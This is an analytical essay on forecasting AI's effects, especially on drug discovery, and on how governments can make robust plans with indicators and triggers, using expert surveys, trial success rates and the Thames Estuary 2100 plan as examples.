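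The ten years and billions of dollars in these statements are typical figures for the whole path to an approved drug, including human trials and the cost of failures, but simulation mainly speeds up the search for a molecule. If that search and the animal tests take four years and the trials and approval take six, cutting the first part to four months reduces the total from ten years to a little over six, and even a thousandfold improvement in design alone could not bring it below six.

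Hassabis's main evidence is AlphaFold's success in predicting the shapes of proteins. This is a precedent, but protein structure prediction suited AI unusually well. In a conversation at Stanford, he said AlphaFold had learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over some 50 years (McDowell, 2026). There is no comparable collection of correct answers for predicting which treatments will cure a disease.

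He was more careful at Stanford than in some earlier interviews. He complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" and said the field should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and do it. He also hoped cheaper discovery, at tens of millions of dollars or less per drug, would let his company develop cures for neglected diseases without needing to make a profit.

Most of Hassabis's forecasts are too hedged to be proved wrong, but in 2025 he said that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported in January that he now expected the first trials by the end of 2026. He later said that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, the tests that come before human trials, according to Quartz (2026). When it announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November,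 Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good preclinical results but still described its first programmes as heading "towards clinical trials". A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development and is not evidence that the company's methods fail, but it shows that even the person in charge could not reliably forecast the next step a year ahead.

### The arithmetic of drug development

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in many more patients. The American biotechnology trade group BIO and its partners calculated how often drugs got past each stage from 2011 to 2020:

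| Stage | Chance of passing | Chance of getting this far from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 15% |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 9% |
| Approval | 91% | 8% |

About 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. That figure is an average over a decade, and the rate differs a lot between diseases.

Phase 2 has the most room for improvement. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate to 58% and changed nothing else, a drug's overall chance of approval would double to about 16%. A 100% pass rate in phase 3 would raise it only to about 14%, and automatic approval after phase 3 only to 9%. Designing molecules a hundred times faster would leave it at 8%, unless the molecules were also better.

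Doubling the phase 2 success rate would reduce the average number of drugs that companies have to test for each success from about 12.5 to a little over six, though each drug would still spend as many years in trials. For a disease with one new candidate a year, the average wait for a candidate that will eventually succeed would fall by about six years, a difference patients might notice.

The calculation assumes that success rates after phase 2 stay the same, but they might change. If AI identified the causes of diseases, more drugs would probably pass phase 3 too. If it only helped companies find patients who make a small phase 2 trial look good, more drugs would fail in phase 3 and much of the gain would disappear.

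### AI-designed drugs and proteins

The early results fit the idea that AI has so far improved molecules more than the choice of targets. In a 2024 count by consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI (88%) had passed phase 1, compared with the usual 52%, and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2, compared with the usual 29%. Ten ordinary drugs would do at least as well in phase 2 about one time in three, so that result could be chance. The high phase 1 rate could reflect safer molecules, though companies may also have picked well-understood targets. If both rates held up and drugs succeeded at the usual rates in later stages, about 18% of such drugs would reach the market.

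One of the best-known cases is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial published in June 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on average in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging because phase 2 is where most drugs fail. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

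The blogger Dubach contrasts Insilico, which he considers the furthest along in clinical trials, with Isomorphic, which leads on computer benchmarks but trails in the clinic. He thinks it plausible but unproven that better models of molecules will lead to better predictions of which drugs work. There is good reason to doubt this, because a better molecule does not help if its target does not matter to the disease. That problem was one of the explanations for Eroom's law.

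AI can also design proteins that don't exist in nature. Amodei cites DeepMind's AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. When DeepMind announced it in 2024, 88% of its designs for one viral protein attached, but none did for a protein involved in autoimmune disease. Laboratories can check fairly quickly whether a protein attaches, which makes this a good problem for AI. A medicine also has to last in the body, reach the right tissue and avoid an immune attack, and testing for those takes longer. Still, in 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that scientists had designed by computer, using methods older than today's AI.

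### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists report that AI speeds up their thinking more than their experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The scientists came from online panels that may have attracted heavy users of AI. Google also sells AI, but a seller has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

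Biology and medicine lack the quick, cheap checks that have helped AI in mathematics. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow and expensive, and may answer only part of the question. Suppose one idea in a thousand is right. A system that can check a million ideas a day will find about a thousand good ones a day, while a laboratory that can test 50 a year will take 20 years on average to find its first.

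Robots could increase the number of tests, but automated laboratories are expensive. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that these laboratories can still do only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

The other remedy is to choose experiments better. If AI could raise the share of good ideas from one in a thousand to one in 50, the same laboratory would expect one success a year. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested this ability with 20 decisions from real laboratory records. AI systems saw the evidence scientists had at the time and had to say what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Across all five systems, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% on those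 about choosing or ranking. No system met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The test treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, although another choice might sometimes have been as good. Its makers also sell data for training AI on such tasks, so they benefit if the systems look weak but fixable. Even so, the results are directly relevant to Amodei's forecast, which assumes an AI that runs research rather than just analysing data.

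This weakness may not last. On five decisions that every system had got wrong, Reilly and colleagues added one sentence directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. It then got all five right. The model seems to have failed to use knowledge it had, and AI companies have often fixed this kind of problem quickly. Better choices would mean fewer wasted experiments, but researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond.

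## What can responsibly be said without a date

People who ask when AI will match human beings usually want a year. Surveys give one, but the year depends so much on how the question is worded that it means little on its own.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Both the 2047 date for machines that outperform people at every task and the 2116 date for machines that can do every occupation come from this survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

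Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, but some respondents may have ignored it. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem harder. A similar gap appeared in 2016, when researchers put full automation 122 years away but expected machines to be able to do every task in only about 45 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

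The form of the question also affects the forecast. In 2023, half of the researchers surveyed estimated the chance that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years, and the other half named the years by which they expected certain chances. The first method gave a 50% chance by about 2057 and the second by about 2040. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Reporting only 2047 leaves out both the chance of an earlier date and the difference between the two methods.

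The expert panel's June 2026 figures concern a different milestone, artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

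The institute's own heading gives 2050 without that assumption. But 80% × 50% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians from separate questions gives only a rough answer.)

These are also forecasts of what panel members will say. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated an early summary in which the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had actually predicted what share of its members would later choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of members to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded the claim after readers found the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

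Company leaders give much earlier dates for vaguer goals. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reports that the OpenAI chief also called GPT-5 smarter than he is, so it is unclear what the 2030 forecast means by surpassing human intelligence. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis thought a system with all the mental abilities of a human being was very likely within five years. By October he expected it in two to three, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" but also called the idea a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

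The published answers therefore run from 2026 to 2116. Two people could agree on which machines will exist in each year until 2116 and still name dates decades apart. Other kinds of statement are easier to defend, although they can be wrong in different ways.

### Ranges, and how wide to make them

A useful range specifies an event or quantity, two limits and the probability that the outcome will fall between them. For example, the panel's experts estimated that if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, there is an even chance that this agreement will come between 2039 and 2065.

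For biotechnology, suppose a company puts 20 drugs into human trials and each has the usual 8% chance of approval. If the drugs succeed or fail independently, there is a 93% chance that zero to three will reach the market. This range would be too narrow if all 20 drugs acted on the same protein, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

The most common fault is a range too narrow for its stated probability. Carlini (2025), an AI security researcher, asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, each as a 90% interval. One question asked what share of the entrants in a major programming contest the best AI system would beat. The answers overlapped so little that, whatever the outcome, "at most half of people can be right". Anyone could have been certain of being right by answering "between 0 and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions.

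Years before the questions settled, Carlini could show that the forecasters as a group were overconfident. If 100 well-calibrated people give 90% intervals on many questions, about 90 of them should be right on a typical question. If no possible outcome lies inside more than 50 of the intervals, at least 50 people will be wrong, and the group must be overconfident. Nobody can yet say which members are overconfident. A few were probably wrong when they answered, because they predicted that the best AI system would place in the bottom half of entrants, and Carlini thinks an existing system would already have done better.

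Very wide intervals are safe but tell people little. One of Carlini's readers put the value of the leading AI companies between $2 billion and $20 trillion. Statisticians discourage both excessive width and missing the outcome by penalising a 90% interval for its width, plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose one forecaster says 2028 to 2030 and another says 2027 to 2060. If the event happens in 2029, the penalties are 2 and 33. If it happens in 2035, they are 102 and 33, so the narrow interval makes sense only for a forecaster with good reason to be sure.

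Pooling people's forecasts can help. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 90% intervals from the 2016 survey of AI researchers had missed only once when the magazine checked them. The miss was the forecast for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had not yet beaten people. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree produces a wide interval even if each person's own interval is narrow. But the article also says that the next survey, from 2022, made the experts seem much less impressive.

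### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast gives the probability that one thing will happen if another does. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical test results. Such a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so forecasts with unlikely conditions will rarely be scored.

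People often mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about causes. Suppose a country might pass a strict AI safety law that would reduce the chance of a major accident by a third. Alarming warning signs have an even chance of appearing beforehand. The legislature has an 80% chance of passing the law if they appear and a 20% chance if they don't.

| Chance of a major accident | With the law | Without the law |
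|---|---|---|
| After warning signs | 20% | 30% |
| Without warning signs | 2% | 3% |
| Conditional forecast, warning signs unknown | 16.4% | 8.4% |

The bottom row is correct as a forecast. If all we know about the future is that the legislature passes the law, an accident is about twice as likely, because the law is a sign that something alarming has happened. A legislator who mistook the figures for the law's effects would vote against a law that makes accidents less likely.

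Comparing like with like solves the problem in this example, since the law lowers the risk in both upper rows. Alexander reports that forecasting experts make a similar suggestion, which is to add background facts to a conditional forecast until only the decision differs. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but easy for AI forecasters to handle. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. Forecasters must also choose facts that come before the decision. If they compared only countries where companies had stopped risky experiments, they would hide one way the law helps.

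A conditional forecast is easily reworded as a causal claim. The biosecurity study asked experts how epidemic risk would change if AI matched a top team of virologists. In a post about the study, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) wrote that recent AI capabilities "could increase the risk" two to five times, which makes AI the cause. The experts may well have meant that, but a world in which AI has reached that level might also have cheaper synthetic DNA and more people who can use it, and those changes could raise the risk too.

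### Orders of events, lower limits and rates

Forecasters can sometimes predict which of two things will come first without knowing when either will happen. For example, the lung drug rentosertib has shown promise in phase 2, while Isomorphic Labs has yet to start human trials. Rentosertib will therefore probably reach patients before any Isomorphic drug, if either succeeds. The order could reverse, because Isomorphic is working on cancer, where regulators sometimes approve drugs after short trials.

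AI has already reversed one expected order of achievements. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to wire a new house about ten years before they could solve a Millennium Prize Problem. AI has now solved two of those problems, but nobody seems to have shown a robot that can wire a house. The researchers had apparently ranked the tasks by how hard people find them.

A lower limit is the earliest time something could happen when it depends on a process that nobody can speed up. The US regulator wants companies to follow patients for up to 15 years after gene editing. Doctors who treated patients with Casgevy in 2024 therefore cannot report 15-year results before 2039, though patients from the first trials will reach 15 years about five years sooner. An AI system released in December 2026 cannot have a ten-year safety record before December 2036.

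Such limits apply to the evidence but not necessarily to the decision. If doctors found a blood test that reliably predicted late side effects, regulators could act years earlier. A claim can also look like a lower limit without being one. *2025 in AI predictions* records the technology executive Bindu Reddy's view that "true AGI" was "at least 18 months away", but there is nothing in the quoted remark about what would take that long.

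A forecaster can also give a rate of change and say what would end it. In April 2026 the best AI system could complete tasks that took people 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. These forecasts imply that task length would double about every seven months through the end of 2026, and roughly every three years after that. At the faster rate, AI would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown, but their forecasts are hard to use unless the experts also say what would cause it, such as a shortage of computing power or money.

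For biotechnology, a forecaster might say that the US regulator will keep approving about 50 new drugs a year until the number of drugs entering phase 3 trials changes substantially. The forecast would be wrong if approvals doubled before that number changed. A condition such as "unless there is a breakthrough" would be too loose, because the forecaster could call anything that ended the trend a breakthrough.

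### Indicators and disagreements

An indicator is useful only if people say in advance what they would conclude from it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind late dates for human-level AI if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if companies automate more than half of AI research. Both events still need exact definitions. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project define a related milestone, the "automated coder", as an AI that writes code well enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This definition is clear, but outsiders could not easily check whether an AI meets it, because no company is likely to face that choice.

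In biology, one indicator could be a repeat of the trial in which AI gave beginners little help in a laboratory. If 30% of participants with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% of those without, that result would support the view that AI now gives beginners practical help. An indicator misleads when it changes for some other reason, for example if the organisers had recruited beginners with more skill than those in the first trial.

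When experts disagree, a good account of the dispute can be more useful than their median forecast. A quarter of the panel's experts gave a probability of 81% or more that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less, so the median of 60% describes neither group. Even forecasters who give similar numbers may have opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some members of the panel attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without the companies needing more staff.

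Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to disputes about whether present methods can reach human-level ability, how quickly AI would then improve, and how fast it would spread through the economy. People may not realise how far apart they are. In the 2023 survey, researchers' answers about when machines would outperform people varied very widely, but only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about this.

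In biology, a central dispute is whether the main limit on discovery is a shortage of talented people, as Dario Amodei argues, or the slowness of experiments. If AI produced many more good ideas over the next few years but the number of tested discoveries hardly rose, that would favour the second view. But an account of a disagreement can misidentify its source. Two people might agree on this question and still disagree about medicine because one of them distrusts regulators.

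### Rewriting "AI will cure most diseases by 2035"

The sentence leaves open what counts as a cure, whether AI has to do all the work, and whether a cure must reach patients by 2035 or only exist in a laboratory. "Most diseases" is the biggest difficulty, because there are around 7,000 known rare diseases alone. At about 50 new drugs a year, the US regulator would approve 450 from 2027 to 2035. Even if each one cured a different rare disease, which is very optimistic, they would cover only about 6% of known rare diseases.

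Even if AI immediately gave companies ten times as many good drugs, seven-year trials would limit the total to about 1,350, enough for less than a fifth of rare diseases. A gene-editing method that doctors could adapt to hundreds of mutations might treat more, but only if regulators approved the method instead of each version. If the goal is to prevent deaths rather than to treat every disease, fewer cures are needed, because heart disease and cancer cause about 40% of American deaths, though each is a large group of diseases.

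A forecaster who believes that AI will greatly improve medicine could defend statements like these:

| Kind | Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | By the end of 2035, regulators will have approved between 2 and 25 of the next 100 AI-discovered drugs to enter human trials (90% chance) | A total outside the range |
| Conditional forecast | If AI doubles the share of drugs that pass phase 2, companies will need to test about six drugs per approval instead of 12 | The share doubles, but companies still need ten |
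| Order of events | AI will halve the time needed to find a new molecule before it halves the length of human trials | Trials become that much shorter first |
| Lower limit | A trial that starts in 2027 and needs ten years of follow-up will not report its main result before 2037 | Regulators accept an earlier sign of success |
| Indicator | If 22 of the next 50 AI-discovered drugs pass phase 2, AI is probably helping companies choose better targets | The companies turn out to have picked easier diseases |

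The range is based on the usual approval rate of 8% and the 18% that AI-discovered drugs would reach if their good early results held up. Chance alone could widen the range from 8 to 18 approvals to about 4 to 25. The lower figure of 2 allows for drugs still in trials at the end of 2035. For the indicator, about 14 or 15 of 50 ordinary drugs would pass phase 2, and 22 or more would pass by chance only about 2% of the time.

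Anyone who defends the original sentence has to explain which of these steps will go much faster, and why. None of this refutes Amodei's forecast of rapid cures, which applies only once powerful AI exists.

### Are hedged statements any use to people who must decide?

A minister deciding whether to fund a programme may feel that an adviser who offers five careful statements is avoiding the question, and this complaint is fair when the hedging contains no information. Willison (2025) quotes Carlini as saying he would not be surprised if, within three to five years, language models did most mental work better than experts. He would also not be surprised if in five years they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways. This describes his uncertainty honestly, but someone who gives the first outcome a 20% chance and someone who gives it 80% could both say the same thing.

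A range of probabilities can settle a decision even when it is wide. Suppose preparing for an event costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of losses if the event happened. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the chance of the event is above 10%, so an adviser's estimate of 15% to 40% is enough for a minister to decide. An adviser whose range is 3% to 40% should say that the evidence does not settle the decision, because giving a single figure of 20% would hide that.

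Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether any action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, such as how progress would differ under different levels of investment. These are more useful, provided that forecasters distinguish what a condition would cause from what it would only indicate.

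Some decisions, such as those about power stations and pension funds, require planning for particular dates. The planner can choose a year and ask how likely the event is to have happened by then. A harder problem is that people remember "2035" and forget the probability and qualifications that came with it. Better wording can only partly prevent this.

### Can forecasters without dates escape scoring?

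People who refuse to name a date can always claim that events have not yet proved them wrong, but a date gives others something to check. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, he expected AI smarter than any human at anything that year or "next year for sure". By August 2026 he was forecasting superhuman ability at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) could not have shown in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the first forecast had failed if Musk had not given a date. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on the first forecast and again on the latest, and got no reply.

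The same history shows that dates do not guarantee accountability. Each new forecast drew attention away from the last and changed both the year and the milestone. Accountability also requires someone to keep the records, count every missed deadline and compare the definitions.

Carefully worded forecasts can be scored even without a single date. "A 10% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040" gives two probabilities to check. A forecast that one event will happen before another can be scored as soon as either happens, and a forecast of an annual rate can be scored every year. Other statements are harder to score. A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met. A forecast of the earliest date for an event can be proved wrong only if the event happens before then, and an explanation of why experts disagree may never be scored.

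Forecasters who make undated forecasts can add predictions that can be checked within a year or two. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine, but will not say when, could forecast how many AI-discovered drugs will enter phase 3 trials by the end of 2028. Carlini urges people to publish as many falsifiable predictions as they can, so that "your future self can keep your past self honest". Repeated misses in the same direction would be a reason to doubt the long-range view, though a good short-term record would not prove it right.

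## Choosing plans that hold up if the forecast is wrong

Planners who can't trust a date can still compare plans. Under deep uncertainty, when people have no agreed odds, they can look for a plan that works tolerably well in many futures instead of the best plan for the likeliest one. The usual method has five steps:

1. List the plans, including doing nothing for now.
2. Describe or simulate many different futures.
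3. Find the futures in which each plan fails.
4. Revise the plans to remove the worst failures, then test them again.
5. Choose indicators to watch, and give each one a trigger, the value at which planners will reconsider or change course.

### An invented example

Suppose a government fears that AI will give criminals a new capability, such as a way to shut down power grids. The government can prepare fully now, wait, or prepare in stages by training staff now and buying equipment when a warning sign appears. The fictional costs below, in millions of pounds, include the preparations and any damage.

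| Plan | Cost if soon | Cost if late | Regret if soon | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare in stages | 35 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future. If the capability comes soon, the best plan costs 20 and waiting costs 100, so waiting has a regret of 80. If it comes late, waiting costs nothing and full preparation costs 20, so full preparation has a regret of 20. Staged preparation has the lowest worst-case regret, although it is not the cheapest plan in either future.

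The government can also compare average costs. If *p* is the chance that the capability comes soon, full preparation costs 20, waiting costs 100*p* on average, and staged preparation costs 35*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 30*p*. Staged preparation is cheaper than waiting if *p* is above 5/70, about 7%, and cheaper than full preparation if *p* is below 50%. Two ministers who put the chance at 10% and 45% should therefore both choose staged preparation, even though they disagree a great deal about AI. A minister confident that the chance is 3% should wait, and one confident that it is 70% should prepare fully.

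Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest can give odd results. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth plan that costs 5 if the capability comes soon and 60 if it comes late. Its largest regret is 60, so the rule would reject it. But it reduces the lowest possible cost in the "soon" future from 20 to 5, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation from 15 to 30. The rule now picks full preparation, whose largest regret is still 20. Regret is therefore better for finding a plan's weak points than for making the decision automatically.

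### Robust decision making

Real problems involve too many possible futures to fit in a table. Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making. A computer runs a simple model of the world many times under different assumptions to find futures in which a plan does badly. They call a plan robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

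They demonstrated the method in 2003 on the problem of limiting pollution during the 21st century without stopping economic growth. Every plan with a fixed level of effort failed in some futures. Moderate efforts were too weak when the environment was fragile, and a crash programme wasted money when it was not. One modest plan did well in simplified versions of three published scenarios, so planners who had tested only those would have thought it safe, but it failed badly after a slight change to the assumptions behind one scenario.

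Lempert and colleagues next tried a target that required rich and poor countries each to clean up production as fast as their economies grew. It looked robust until a computer search from 500 random starting points found a future in which cleaning up in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the target wrecked their economies. The final plan kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost exceeded 1% of a region's output. It did much better where the original target was too expensive, though the computer still found futures in which it failed.

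This was a demonstration, not advice about pollution. It shows that a search can expose failures that a few hand-picked scenarios miss, but only failures the model can represent.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which planners first work out the conditions under which each action will no longer be good enough. A sea wall, for example, might be too low once the sea has risen by half a metre, whether that happens in 2060 or 2100. Planners then draw something like a metro map, in which each line is an action, the end of the line is the point at which that action stops working, and the stations are places to change to another action.

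In one illustrative map, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four possible replacements would last the rest of the century, one would last only about five more years, and one would last unless a particular scenario occurred. The short-lived action could be a waste of money or a cheap way to gain time to learn more. The map shows planners which choices would remain open after that action, but not whether it is worth the money.

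London has had a plan of this kind since 2012. The city's defences against the tidal Thames include walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that the Environment Agency closes against very high tides. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) review describes ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of barrier closures. When the evidence changes, the agency can move the dates for raising the defences but does not expect to change the planned heights. If projections change a great deal, it can switch to a different set of actions.

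The agency tries to keep closures below an average of 50 a year, because frequent closures wear the barrier out and leave less time to maintain it. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. The original plan was to raise those walls by 2065 and upgrade or replace the barrier by 2070.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) check found that the sea had been rising by about 4.5 millimetres a year, slightly faster than projected. In 2023 the agency brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward to 2050 and left the barrier's date at 2070. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* press release attributes the change to accelerating sea level rise and better climate models. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) attributes it only to the barrier having to close more often, and says the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had anticipated.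 If so, an agency that had monitored only sea level might have missed the problem.

The agency therefore changed its plan 27 years before the new deadline, without starting again. The work may still not be finished on time, because the agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences and depends on many other owners. The IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the total cost at £16 billion.

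The Thames is also an easy case, because the sea rises by millimetres a year and anyone can measure it. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. That would be far too slow for AI, since the length of the tasks it can complete might double twelve times in five years.

Evidence that the method leads to better decisions is thin. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers. Of these, 167 included a case study, and 68 of the case studies involved the people affected or responsible, but their involvement does not mean a government adopted the resulting plan. Two members of the review team had also helped to develop the method. A proper test would compare London with an otherwise identical city that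 followed a different plan, and no such city exists.

### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts to build scenarios, rather than design a single plan around a best estimate. They want governments to prepare for human-level AI to arrive early without first agreeing how likely that is, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan, and to keep preparing for later dates as well.

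Governments could time security measures according to what AI can do, and aid for workers according to its measured effect on jobs, but they have to set up that aid in advance. Support for research and training should continue whatever people believe about when advances will come, because laboratories and skilled staff take years to build up.

Their two triggers for reconsidering late dates are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. The second may be close. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI's help is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. If that is right, and AI does its part of the work instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed, AI is doing about 41% of the work. This is only a rough guide, because progress also depends on computing power and there is no agreed way to measure AI's share.

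Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to require a review rather than a fixed response. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and nobody can fully foresee the circumstances that determine the right response. However, a government can hold a review and then do nothing. An automatic response makes more sense when the measure is reliable and delay is dangerous, as when forecasters predict a tide high enough to flood London.

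### Two plans with triggers

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. In biology, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the safeguards to its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

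In the later laboratory trial, AI models from that summer gave beginners little measurable help, which suggests OpenAI may have acted early. Acting early was still reasonable, because people could die if needed safeguards were missing, whereas unnecessary ones mainly inconvenience legitimate users. A weakness of the framework is that the company selling the model decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can also rewrite the rules.

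Britain's preparations for pandemic flu combine early action with measures triggered by a pandemic. The manufacturer CSL Seqirus has agreed to produce more than 100 million doses of vaccine for the government if a flu pandemic begins. The government can't stockpile a perfectly matched vaccine because nobody knows which strain will cause the pandemic, and making one usually takes five or six months after scientists identify the strain. So in 2024 it also bought about five million doses of a vaccine against H5 bird flu, which might give some protection in the meantime. If the next pandemic comes from another type of flu, those doses will probably be wasted, but the production agreement will still be useful.

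### Probabilities that enter unannounced

Critics object that planners who claim not to use probabilities still rely on them when choosing which futures to test. Lempert and colleagues discarded 837 of the 1,502 futures from one computer search because the population figures for 2050 seemed implausible, which was an implicit judgement about probability. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds can also bring in probabilities. If analysts simulate 900 futures with slow AI progress and 100 with fast progress, a plan that fails whenever progress is fast can still pass 90% of the tests.

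Lempert and colleagues accept that the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures is too narrow. They advise including doubtful futures at first and removing one later only if it affects the result and still looks implausible on reflection. Planners can also bring in probabilities at the end by calculating how likely the bad futures would have to be for another plan to be better. In the invented example, the ministers need only decide whether the chance of "soon" is between 7% and 50%. This works well for futures that somebody has described, but it does not help with those that nobody has imagined.

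### Costly plans and timid plans

Preparing for every danger can be expensive. If a government faced 20 threats like the one in the example, staged preparation for all of them would cost £100 million even if none came soon. Sarma and colleagues warn that the usual argument, that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, can justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules also do harm that is hard to see, such as preventing research.

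One suggestion is to start with measures that are useful in many futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. A government would want such people whether human-level AI came in 2030 or 2050. But this advice mostly helps with the easy choices, and a government will still have to decide whether to pay for measures that are useful only if human-level AI comes soon.

Robust plans can also be too cautious, because avoiding large regrets often means giving up the largest gains. How much this matters depends on how many chances the planner has. A research funder with 100 independent projects can back ambitious ones, since a few successes can make up for many failures. London, with one tidal river, can't offset a catastrophic flood with successes elsewhere.

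### Triggers that come too late

In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds meant to send money to poor countries during an outbreak. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because the terms also required deaths in a second country. Covid-19 met the conditions only in April 2020, more than two months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The bank had chosen conditions that investors could verify, but they took too long to meet for the money to reach patients in time.

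Suppose, in the same example, that the warning comes too late and staged preparation costs 105, the 5 already spent plus 100 in damage. Its largest regret rises from 15 to 85, so a government that wants to limit its worst regret should prepare fully now. A government that cares about average cost may still prefer stages. If the chance of "soon" is 20%, full preparation and waiting both cost 20 on average, and staged preparation costs less as long as the warning fails less than about 64% of the time.

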